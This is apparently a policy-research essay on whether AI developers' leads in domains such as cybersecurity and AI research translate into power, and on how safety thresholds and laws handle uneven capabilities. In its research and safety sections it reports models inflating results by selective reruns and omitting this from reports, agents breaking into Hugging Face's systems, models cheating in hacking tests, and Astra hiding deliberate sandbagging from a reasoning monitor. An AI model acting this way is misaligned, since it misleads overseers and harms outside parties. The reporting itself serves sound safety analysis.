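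| AI research | Strongly, if AI can do most of it | Better models in other domains | Not directly | Computing power, judgement |
| Cybersecurity | Weakly | Money, secrets, stolen models | Yes | Access to targets; for defenders, time to install fixes |
| Strategy and persuasion | Somewhat | Allies, better use of other resources | Partly | Trust, attention, experience |
| Weapons and industrial technology | Slowly | Military strength, wealth | Yes, for weapons | Factories, materials, testing |
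| Commercial work | Through revenue | Money for computing power | No | Customers' ability to change how they work |

Cybersecurity has the most direct hostile use. An attacker needs no permission and may not need much money, as GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox showed. But an advantage can disappear quickly, because a flaw stops being useful once everyone has installed the fix.

Installing fixes is now the slow part of defending software. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, more than people could promptly patch. A rival that can find the same flaws can attack until the patches are in place.

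A lead in cybersecurity could also cancel a rival's lead in other domains. A developer that stole a rival's best model would match that rival in every domain at once, although it would need enough computing power to run as many copies.

Strategy and persuasion appear on both lists, but they are the hardest abilities to assess. We can learn little about them from the rankings that developers compete on. They are also hard to train, since a negotiation or an election campaign may take months to produce a result, and nobody can observe what different advice would have achieved. Opponents can get good advice too, and people can refuse to listen. A strategic advantage probably matters most to someone who already has money, weapons or access to computer systems and could use them better.

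Weapons are designed to work against unwilling opponents, but a developer needs factories, materials and tests to turn a weapon design into an arsenal. Anthropic accepts that even an AI that could build its own successors would not immediately change industrial production. The delay is shorter for someone who can take over existing weapons, which is one reason to worry about cyber offence and weapons together.

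Commercial work gives developers power mainly through revenue, which pays for chips and staff. If Kan and colleagues are right that early AI revenue will be concentrated in a few fields, a small lead in chip design or trading could earn more than a large lead in ordinary office work.

Commercial gains, though, depend on customers, who change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Slow change limits a commercial lead much more than a cyber lead. A hospital has to reorganise its work to benefit from AI, but an attacker can use AI to break into its records without the hospital changing anything.

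Cybersecurity probably matters most for power over the next few months, because an attacker needs little besides the model. AI research could matter more over several years, since it might improve a developer's models in every other domain. That would require that AI speeds up AI research, that the developer keeps the gain to itself, and that the gain spreads to other domains.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

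Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is speeding up their work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

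AI models have improved most on tasks with a clear score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly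 to full-size models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up a system.

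OpenAI followed this in November with a second report on research acceleration, which covers where agents remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a trained model. So even AI research requires several distinct abilities, and a developer could automate much of it while still needing people for the rest.

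JS Denain of Epoch AI said on Lambert's podcast in September that the companies' published data did not convince him that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the coding agent Codex was doubling every month. This suggests that they find it valuable, but some of the growth may come from their switching from ChatGPT.

### The slow parts of research

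Speeding up most of a job may not speed up the whole job by much. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the original work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only 4.8 times faster. If AI helps with half the work, the overall speed-up is just under two. Anthropic has already met this problem, since its staff now produce so much code that human review holds them up.

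Judgement may be one of the slow parts. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a wrong turn, and had models propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The 64% result is good evidence that Claude can catch some mistakes, but replacing a good researcher's decisions with a model's would often make things worse.

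Anthropic has two answers to this. The first is that breakthroughs needing exceptional judgement are rare, and most progress comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. The second is that judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. The rise from 51% to 64% gives the second answer some support.

Computing power is the other likely limit. Agents can write a hundred experiments in the time a person writes one, but each experiment needs chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, far slower than the growth in the number of experiments agents could propose. Agents can ease this limit by making programs more efficient, which is the kind of measurable task they do well.

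### InnovationEval

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether AI can do a whole research project, from the first idea to a working method. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 125 GPUs for a day, and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their improvement with that of SDPO, a technique whose paper neither model had seen.

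Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's technique gave 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. At similar training times, it gave only 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. If people have to check every result carefully enough to catch this, they lose some of the time that AI saves.

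A shortage of ideas does not fully explain the failure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are new enough to have learned about SDPO in training, yet neither matched the original result. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result, even when given the text of the paper.

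So far InnovationEval has covered only one paper, a successful one. Many human researchers would also fail to match SDPO with the same budget, so Sol's 15% doesn't mean it is 15% as good as a researcher. The result is still strong evidence that these models could not run a research programme unsupervised. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the test, and Owen and Bye stress how quickly models have been improving.

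### Research without a clear score

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Most evaluations of AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, so they may overstate AI's abilities.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model in a different harness failed in similar ways.

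The agents had some impressive ideas but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. Because they left so much of that budget unused, more computing power would not have helped them.

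Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Several of the researchers were publicly sceptical of explosive AI progress before they ran the test, though they acknowledge this and recruited colleagues with different views. InnovationEval had a clear score and Epoch AI ran it independently, yet agents fell far short of the human result there too. This result makes the two rejections more convincing evidence, but it also suggests that a clear score is not enough to make research easy for AI. The difficulties were not identical, since in InnovationEval even models that knew the method struggled to carry it out.

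AI therefore speeds up AI research, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the automation of AI research. Most of that evidence is what companies choose to release. Epoch AI has proposed tracking over sixty research tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one, which would make the slow parts easier to identify.

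### Does the developer that has it keep the gain?

Rivals can copy ideas. SDPO was published in a paper, and within months two competing developers had models whose outputs seemed to reflect its details. Researchers also change employers, and followers can train on the outputs of a leader's public models. This helps explain why leads in 2026 often lasted only weeks or months.

But a rival that knows about an idea may still be unable to use it. Astra and Fable 5.1 knew about SDPO and couldn't match it. A rival would also need enough computing power to put a copied idea to work. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $5.75 million per researcher. A smaller developer with equally good agents might be unable to use them on this scale.

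A leader could keep more of its gain by keeping its best model private. Rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use, and they may not know what it can do. But the leader would give up revenue from that model and would need security good enough to prevent its theft.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now have agents that do much of their engineering, and both reported large effects within a few months of each other. If several developers speed up at about the same time, automating AI research moves the whole frontier forward faster without necessarily helping any one of them get ahead of the others.

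### Does the gain spread to other domains?

Anthropic expects that a system able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science. The general factor in benchmark scores makes this plausible. Even if skills don't transfer, automated researchers could build training tasks for one domain at a time, such as law, then biology, then chip design, though this would take more work.

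Current agents are not close to transforming other sciences by themselves. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine frontier agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

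Better models may fix this, but some delays don't come from the model. Kapoor and colleagues say that in medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to ask how to speed up trials rather than proof that AI will change little. Anthropic agrees that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

The gain from automating AI research should therefore spread fastest to domains where a computer can run the tests, such as software, cybersecurity and parts of mathematics. It should reach medicine, manufacturing and weapons more slowly. A developer that automated AI research might become much better at hacking within months but still need years to get factories built.

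### Many small pieces or a few big ones?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one project could improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a name for such rapid improvement.

Hanson argued that a mind is powerful mainly because it contains many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. Each improvement therefore helps only a little, and no single team can produce more than a small share of them. Teams that buy, copy and exchange pieces will do better than one that tries to make everything itself. On this view, AI could make the world economy grow much faster, but many developers and their suppliers would share in the growth.

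Yudkowsky replied that a few changes in design can matter enormously. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same parts, yet humans developed science and chimpanzees did not. He also thought past economic growth was a poor guide, because human inventions gave people better tools but left their brains much the same. An AI that improves its own ability to do AI research would also be changing the mind that does the inventing. On trade, he argued that parts of one AI might not work in another, and that a project far ahead would have little reason to share.

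Developments since then support parts of both arguments. One basic network design works well for languages, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view that general improvements exist. But developers also spend heavily on training tasks for individual industries, and several have stayed within months of each other, as Hanson would expect. This evidence doesn't show what would happen if AI did most of the research, because that hasn't happened yet.

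Hanson's argument is stronger against a lead gained from a single brilliant insight than against one gained from a large automated workforce. If progress needs ten thousand small improvements, a developer with enough automated researchers might make most of them itself. It would then depend less on other teams, provided it had the computing power to test all those improvements.

### What a speed-up does to a three-month lead

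Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, both improve by one point a month, and Alder is three months ahead. At a score of 100, a model becomes good enough at AI research to double its developer's rate of improvement. Alder reaches 100 at month 0 and then improves by two points a month. Birch reaches 100 at month 3 and then does the same.

By then Alder is at 106, so the capability gap has doubled from three points to six. It stays at six because both developers now improve at the same rate. But the calendar gap is still three months, since Alder reaches 106 at month 3 and Birch reaches it at month 6.

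Now suppose that speed doubles again with every eight points of capability above 100. The first eight points take four months, the next eight take two, and the next eight take one.

| Month | Alder, one doubling | Birch, one doubling | Gap | Alder, repeated doubling | Birch, repeated doubling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 3 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 106 | 100 | 6 |
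| 6 | 112 | 106 | 6 | 116 | 106 | 10 |
| 7 | 114 | 108 | 6 | 124 | 108 | 16 |
| 7.5 | 115 | 109 | 6 | 132 | 110 | 22 |

The capability gap now keeps growing, but Birch still reaches every score exactly three months after Alder. The lag stays the same under any pattern of acceleration in which a developer's speed depends only on its own capability, because Birch then follows Alder's path three months later. If five points doubled the length of task a model can complete, as five ECI points do, Alder's models could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as Birch's at month 0 and 21 times as long at month 7.5.

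If this pattern of doubling continued, Alder would reach infinite capability at month 8, so computing power or some other limit must slow it down before then. Once Alder slows, Birch can start to close the capability gap, unless Alder has already used its advantage to do something that Birch can't undo.

The calendar gap changes only if one developer affects the other's path or they have different resources. If Birch copies some of Alder's methods and gets from 100 to 108 in two months instead of four, it arrives at month 5, only one month behind. If Alder uses its extra revenue to buy chips that Birch needed, slowing Birch to six months, Birch arrives at month 9, five months behind.

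## Which domains matter most for safety?

A lead over rivals can give a developer power, but a model can be dangerous without leading in any domain. Safety depends on whether the model can do a particular harmful thing, such as break into a hospital's computers or help an amateur make a pathogen. A model may be able to do either of these things even if it is bad at contract law and mathematics.

A regulator who relies on averages can therefore focus on the wrong developer. Suppose Alder's best model scores 95 in mathematics, 95 in software, 70 in biology and 60 in cybersecurity, while Birch's best model scores 55, 75, 60 and 90 in the same domains. Alder's average is 80 and Birch's is 70. If a model can do serious damage once it scores 80 in cybersecurity, a regulator who examines only models with an average above 75 will examine Alder's and miss Birch's.

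### The developers' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets separate thresholds for dangerous abilities in each domain and commits the company to respond when a model reaches one. In the table below, the OpenAI column follows the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The Anthropic column follows Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and the Google DeepMind column describes the company's framework as revised in September 2025.

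| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop new ones, or does all the engineering itself | CB-1: helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2: helps expert-backed teams make new ones, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Helps people with few resources cause mass casualties |
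| Cybersecurity | Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems | None among the four threats assessed | Gives attackers enough help to cause severe extra harm |
| AI research | High and Critical levels of "self-improvement" | Compresses two years of progress into one | Greatly accelerates AI progress, or automates research teams |
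| Acting against human control | No separate level | Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage | Exploratory levels |
| Manipulating people | None | None among the four threats assessed | Changes beliefs and behaviour harmfully on a large scale |

The three companies largely agree about weapons and AI research but not about other domains. Bostrom and Davidson and colleagues both list persuasion among the abilities that help someone seize power, but of the three companies, only Google DeepMind sets a threshold for it.

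Even within one domain, the thresholds depend on specific skills. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon is practical laboratory work, so it tests whether models can spot what went wrong in an experiment. GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four such tests. On one of those three, a 60-question test, Astra got 63% right, well below the experts' 80%, but it had refused many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Counting refusals this way is sensible in a safety test, where the worst case matters, but a ranking of models by usefulness would give no credit for them.

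### Laws that start from computing power

Lawmakers have mostly identified frontier models by how much computation went into training them. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts computation used for later fine-tuning.

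A model that leads in only one domain can fall outside both laws. They cover models built for a wide range of tasks, so a model trained only on protein sequences could be the best in the world at designing viruses and not be covered. A general-purpose model with an unusual strength in one domain could also fall below their thresholds. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but only if someone notices that strength.

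Two versions of one model can also pose different risks despite having the same training computation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that they are the same trained network. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block work in cybersecurity and biology, and lets a few vetted partners use Mythos 5 without them. A criminal would therefore get far more help from Mythos 5.

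The EU mainly uses training computation to decide which companies have extra duties. Through its code of practice, it then asks these companies to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control separately. Computation is a crude measure and would be seriously flawed as the only test, but it is good enough for choosing which companies to examine, as long as the examination covers each domain.

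### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was cautious about Mythos Preview before it knew how good the model was at hacking. Early signs in training suggested very strong general capabilities, so the company spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely on 24 February 2026. In later testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

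Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The model found another flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

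On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic said its decision to restrict the release of Mythos Preview did not come from its own policy. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 or the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident about research than it had been for any earlier model. It treated the model as possibly having CB-1 abilities, added protections against weapons work, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic held back its best model because of its ability in a domain for which the policy had no threshold, which shows that a framework built on domains can leave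 out an important one.

The restriction also kept customers from using Mythos Preview for law, mathematics or anything else. Nine weeks later, Anthropic took a narrower approach with Fable 5, which passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is therefore about as good as Opus 4.8 at cyberattacks and about as good as Mythos 5 at most other things. Anthropic also made Fable 5 send Opus 4.8 requests for help building frontier language models, because the company worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards.

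The unusual strength also appeared in a publicly available model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, the public Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Safeguards are now a large part of the difference between Anthropic's public and restricted models.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework included cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and repeated it in the system card at launch two days later.

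Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence of its ability because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore made a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

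The best evidence comes from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. It could run up to 64 subagents, or helper copies, at once. In 29 hours, it broke out of a browser's protections and could run programs on the computer. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

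An outside test by the security company Irregular was less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its published laboratory attacks cover one browser and one operating system. The designation therefore seems cautious, which is reasonable because a test shows only the least a model can do, and OpenAI gave Astra internet access while Irregular did not.

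Astra's improvement over Sol was far from uniform:

| Test | Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges | Cybersecurity | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Breaking software like that in OpenAI's own systems | Cybersecurity | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Predicting whether altered viral shells will assemble | Biology | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | Biology | 0.43 | 0.45 |
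| Predicting how mutations change a protein | Biology | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Astra scored below OpenAI's warning level on all three biology tests, which are proxies for designing new pathogens. OpenAI rated it High in biology but not Critical. In AI research, Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, but this was still below the warning level for High. Astra therefore has three ratings, and a developer that averaged them would put too little effort into safeguards for cybersecurity or too much into those for the other two domains.

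A model with Astra's skills can also cause harm without a malicious user. Before the launch, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve security. Safeguards against such accidents have to be in place during development, before a model could appear in any public ranking.

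### How soon did rivals catch up?

Britain's AISI tests models from different developers on the same simulated attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a company network, and succeeded in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

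OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, or about two months after Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview widely in February. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded three times in ten, matching Anthropic's first published result. But that result came from an early version of Mythos Preview. A later version succeeded six times in ten and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Every other model failed to complete Cooling Tower.

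According to UK AISI and CAISI, four public closed models had completed The Last Ones by late July, and so had the open-weight Kimi K3. Anthropic's restrictions therefore gave defenders some time but could not keep the ability rare for long. The simulated networks used in such tests have no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one shows only that a model can attack small, poorly defended networks.

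AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or reliably keep its safeguards in place. It measured a lag of about four months on short, separate tasks and almost seven on network attacks. Counting from 7 April, that would give defenders until some time between early August and early November. GLM-5.3 was breaking into new versions of Firefox by the autumn, though AISI warns that the earlier lag may not predict how quickly open models match Mythos Preview.

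Price also affects how much time defenders have. A full attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts help only against targets that the weaker model has some chance of breaking, but many networks are poorly protected.

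### Can a general score give enough warning?

Some people would argue that regulators don't need these separate tests, because a model with strong enough general capabilities will also be dangerous in specific domains. Anthropic's experience supports this view. It calls Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability", since a model that understands complex software can also find its flaws. Anthropic also checked the model early because it seemed strong overall, while the list of domains in its policy left out cybersecurity.

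The Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, is a good test of this argument. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Their general capability scores were about a point apart, although Mythos Preview's came from Anthropic's own variant of the index. A regulator who looked only at general scores would have expected the two models to be about equally good at hacking.

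An error of seven months is large for a warning system because it equals the longest time defenders could expect to have before open-weight models caught up on AISI's networks.

A regulator could allow for such surprises by setting the general trigger lower. Epoch AI scales the Cyber ECI to the general pace of about 14 points a year, so seven months corresponds to about eight points and 13 months to about 15. Suppose a typical model becomes dangerous in cybersecurity at a general score of 165. To allow for a model as far ahead as Mythos Preview, the trigger would need to be about 157, or 150 to cover the top of the uncertainty range. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the lower trigger would cover every leading model since then and several open-weight ones. The allowance needed might be smaller, since Mythos Preview was probably ahead of the trend in other domains too.

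Astra is a harder case for the general approach. At its launch, Artificial Analysis' index put it level with Sol, so a regulator using that index would have had no reason to treat the two models differently. Yet OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and Sol only High. The general ECI did rank Astra above Sol, so whether a general trigger works depends partly on which index the regulator chooses.

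The reverse error is possible too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro briefly led the general ECI in late 2025, but it scored 0% on an early version of CyScenarioBench. Applying strict cybersecurity safeguards to the top-ranked model would have had little benefit then.

General capability is a useful sign of when to start testing a model, especially for dangers nobody has thought to list, but it is a poor basis for deciding which safeguards the model needs. Dangerous-capability tests can take weeks and need scarce experts, so the best use of that time and expertise is probably to set a low threshold of general capability that triggers separate tests in each domain.

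### Does defence keep pace with attack?

Evaluators measure attack much more often than defence. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's June analysis, a Microsoft test of writing rules that detect intruders, was explicitly about defence. The defensive Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, which has no tasks that require building a working attack, has begun to correct this imbalance. A single cybersecurity score that mixes attack and defence may hide the difference that matters most for safety, between a model's ability to attack and its ability to defend.

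Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview's advantage seems to have been mainly in building attacks. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its skill at building attacks also helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks defenders benefited mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

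Defenders found more flaws after Mythos Preview was released. Mantell and Stewart report that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. Much of the increase may come from the money spent on searching, including Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

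Safeguards against attackers can hinder defenders, who may also need to build a working attack. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. How well defenders keep pace therefore depends on how quickly a developer can vet them, as well as on its models' skill.

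Alignment also needs to keep pace, and the evidence on Astra is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Astra is better at hiding its reasoning. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes and fewer than 11% of Astra's.

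That result matters for every threshold in this domain-by-domain approach, because a model that deliberately did badly on a biology or cybersecurity test would seem safer than it is. OpenAI found no sign that Astra does this without being told to, but concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried.

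## Does a split frontier keep power divided?

Safety tests can limit what a developer releases, but they do little to stop one developer from becoming far more powerful than the rest. Some people expect competition to prevent that. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong* that AI doesn't look like a winner-takes-all market, because the leading developers are neck and neck. Split leads seem to add further protection, since a developer that is ahead in one domain is behind in another. Set out in steps, the optimistic argument is:

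1. Different developers lead in different important domains.
2. Each lead gives its holder some ability to check the others or bargain with them.
3. No developer can turn its own lead into a lead everywhere before the rest respond.
4. So no single developer gains control, meaning enough power to get its way against everyone else.

### Are the important leads really split?

The best evidence that different developers lead in the domains that matter for power comes from GDPx. On 2 November, OpenAI led that test in AI research and Meta led in cybersecurity, the two domains that probably matter most. Brookings also finds a split between countries, with the United States ahead in agentic models and software, and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count at least five AI races between the two countries.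 These include races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy, so a country could win one and lose another.

But one domain may outweigh all the others. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a country that fell behind in superintelligence couldn't make up for it elsewhere, as it could with one or two ordinary military technologies, because whoever had superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing new technologies. If he is right, it hardly matters that four developers share the lead across eleven domains, because the one leading in AI research could use that lead to gain all the others.

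### What can a developer do with its lead?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project to build human-level AI with several competing ones. Competitors have the expertise to notice wrongdoing at a rival, such as making a model secretly loyal to a few people, and a motive to expose it. Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models instead of keeping them to themselves, which leaves everyone else better equipped. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that many organisations would test AI systems more thoroughly than one would, and so be harder for a deceptive system to fool.

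These checks require several capable developers, but they would work just as well if every developer were equally good at everything. Leading in one domain gives a developer extra leverage only if the developer can withhold something others need or do something they fear.

Most leads in 2026 were too small to give a developer much leverage over its customers. Suppose a company relied on Claude Opus 5.5 for software and Anthropic cut it off. The company could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored four percentage points lower on FrontierCode in October. That drop would have been annoying, but hardly enough to make the company obey Anthropic. Anthropic had much more leverage in April, when it chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software.

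Small leads weaken the argument that power stays divided because different developers lead in different domains, but they support its conclusion. If every major developer is within a few points of the best in every important domain, each can defend itself fairly well and replace most of what a rival withholds. Power then stays divided because the developers are close, regardless of who leads in each domain.

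### How abilities combine

How much power a developer gets from an uneven profile depends on how abilities in different domains combine. Suppose developer P scores 9 and 3 in two domains, Q scores 3 and 9, and R scores 6 and 6. If power is the sum of the scores, all three are equal at 12. If power depends only on the highest score, P and Q beat R by 9 to 6. If it depends only on the lowest score, R beats both of them by 6 to 3, even though it leads in neither domain.

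The economist Charles Jones puts these cases on one scale in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010). He uses the power mean, which for two abilities x and y is

((x^η + y^η) / 2)^(1/η)

The number η (eta) controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When η is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As η falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller score, and as η rises towards infinity, it approaches the larger one. The last column shows what P and Q could do together if each handled the domain it is better at.

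| What decides | η | P (9, 3) | Q (3, 9) | R (6, 6) | P and Q together (9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest ability | −∞ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
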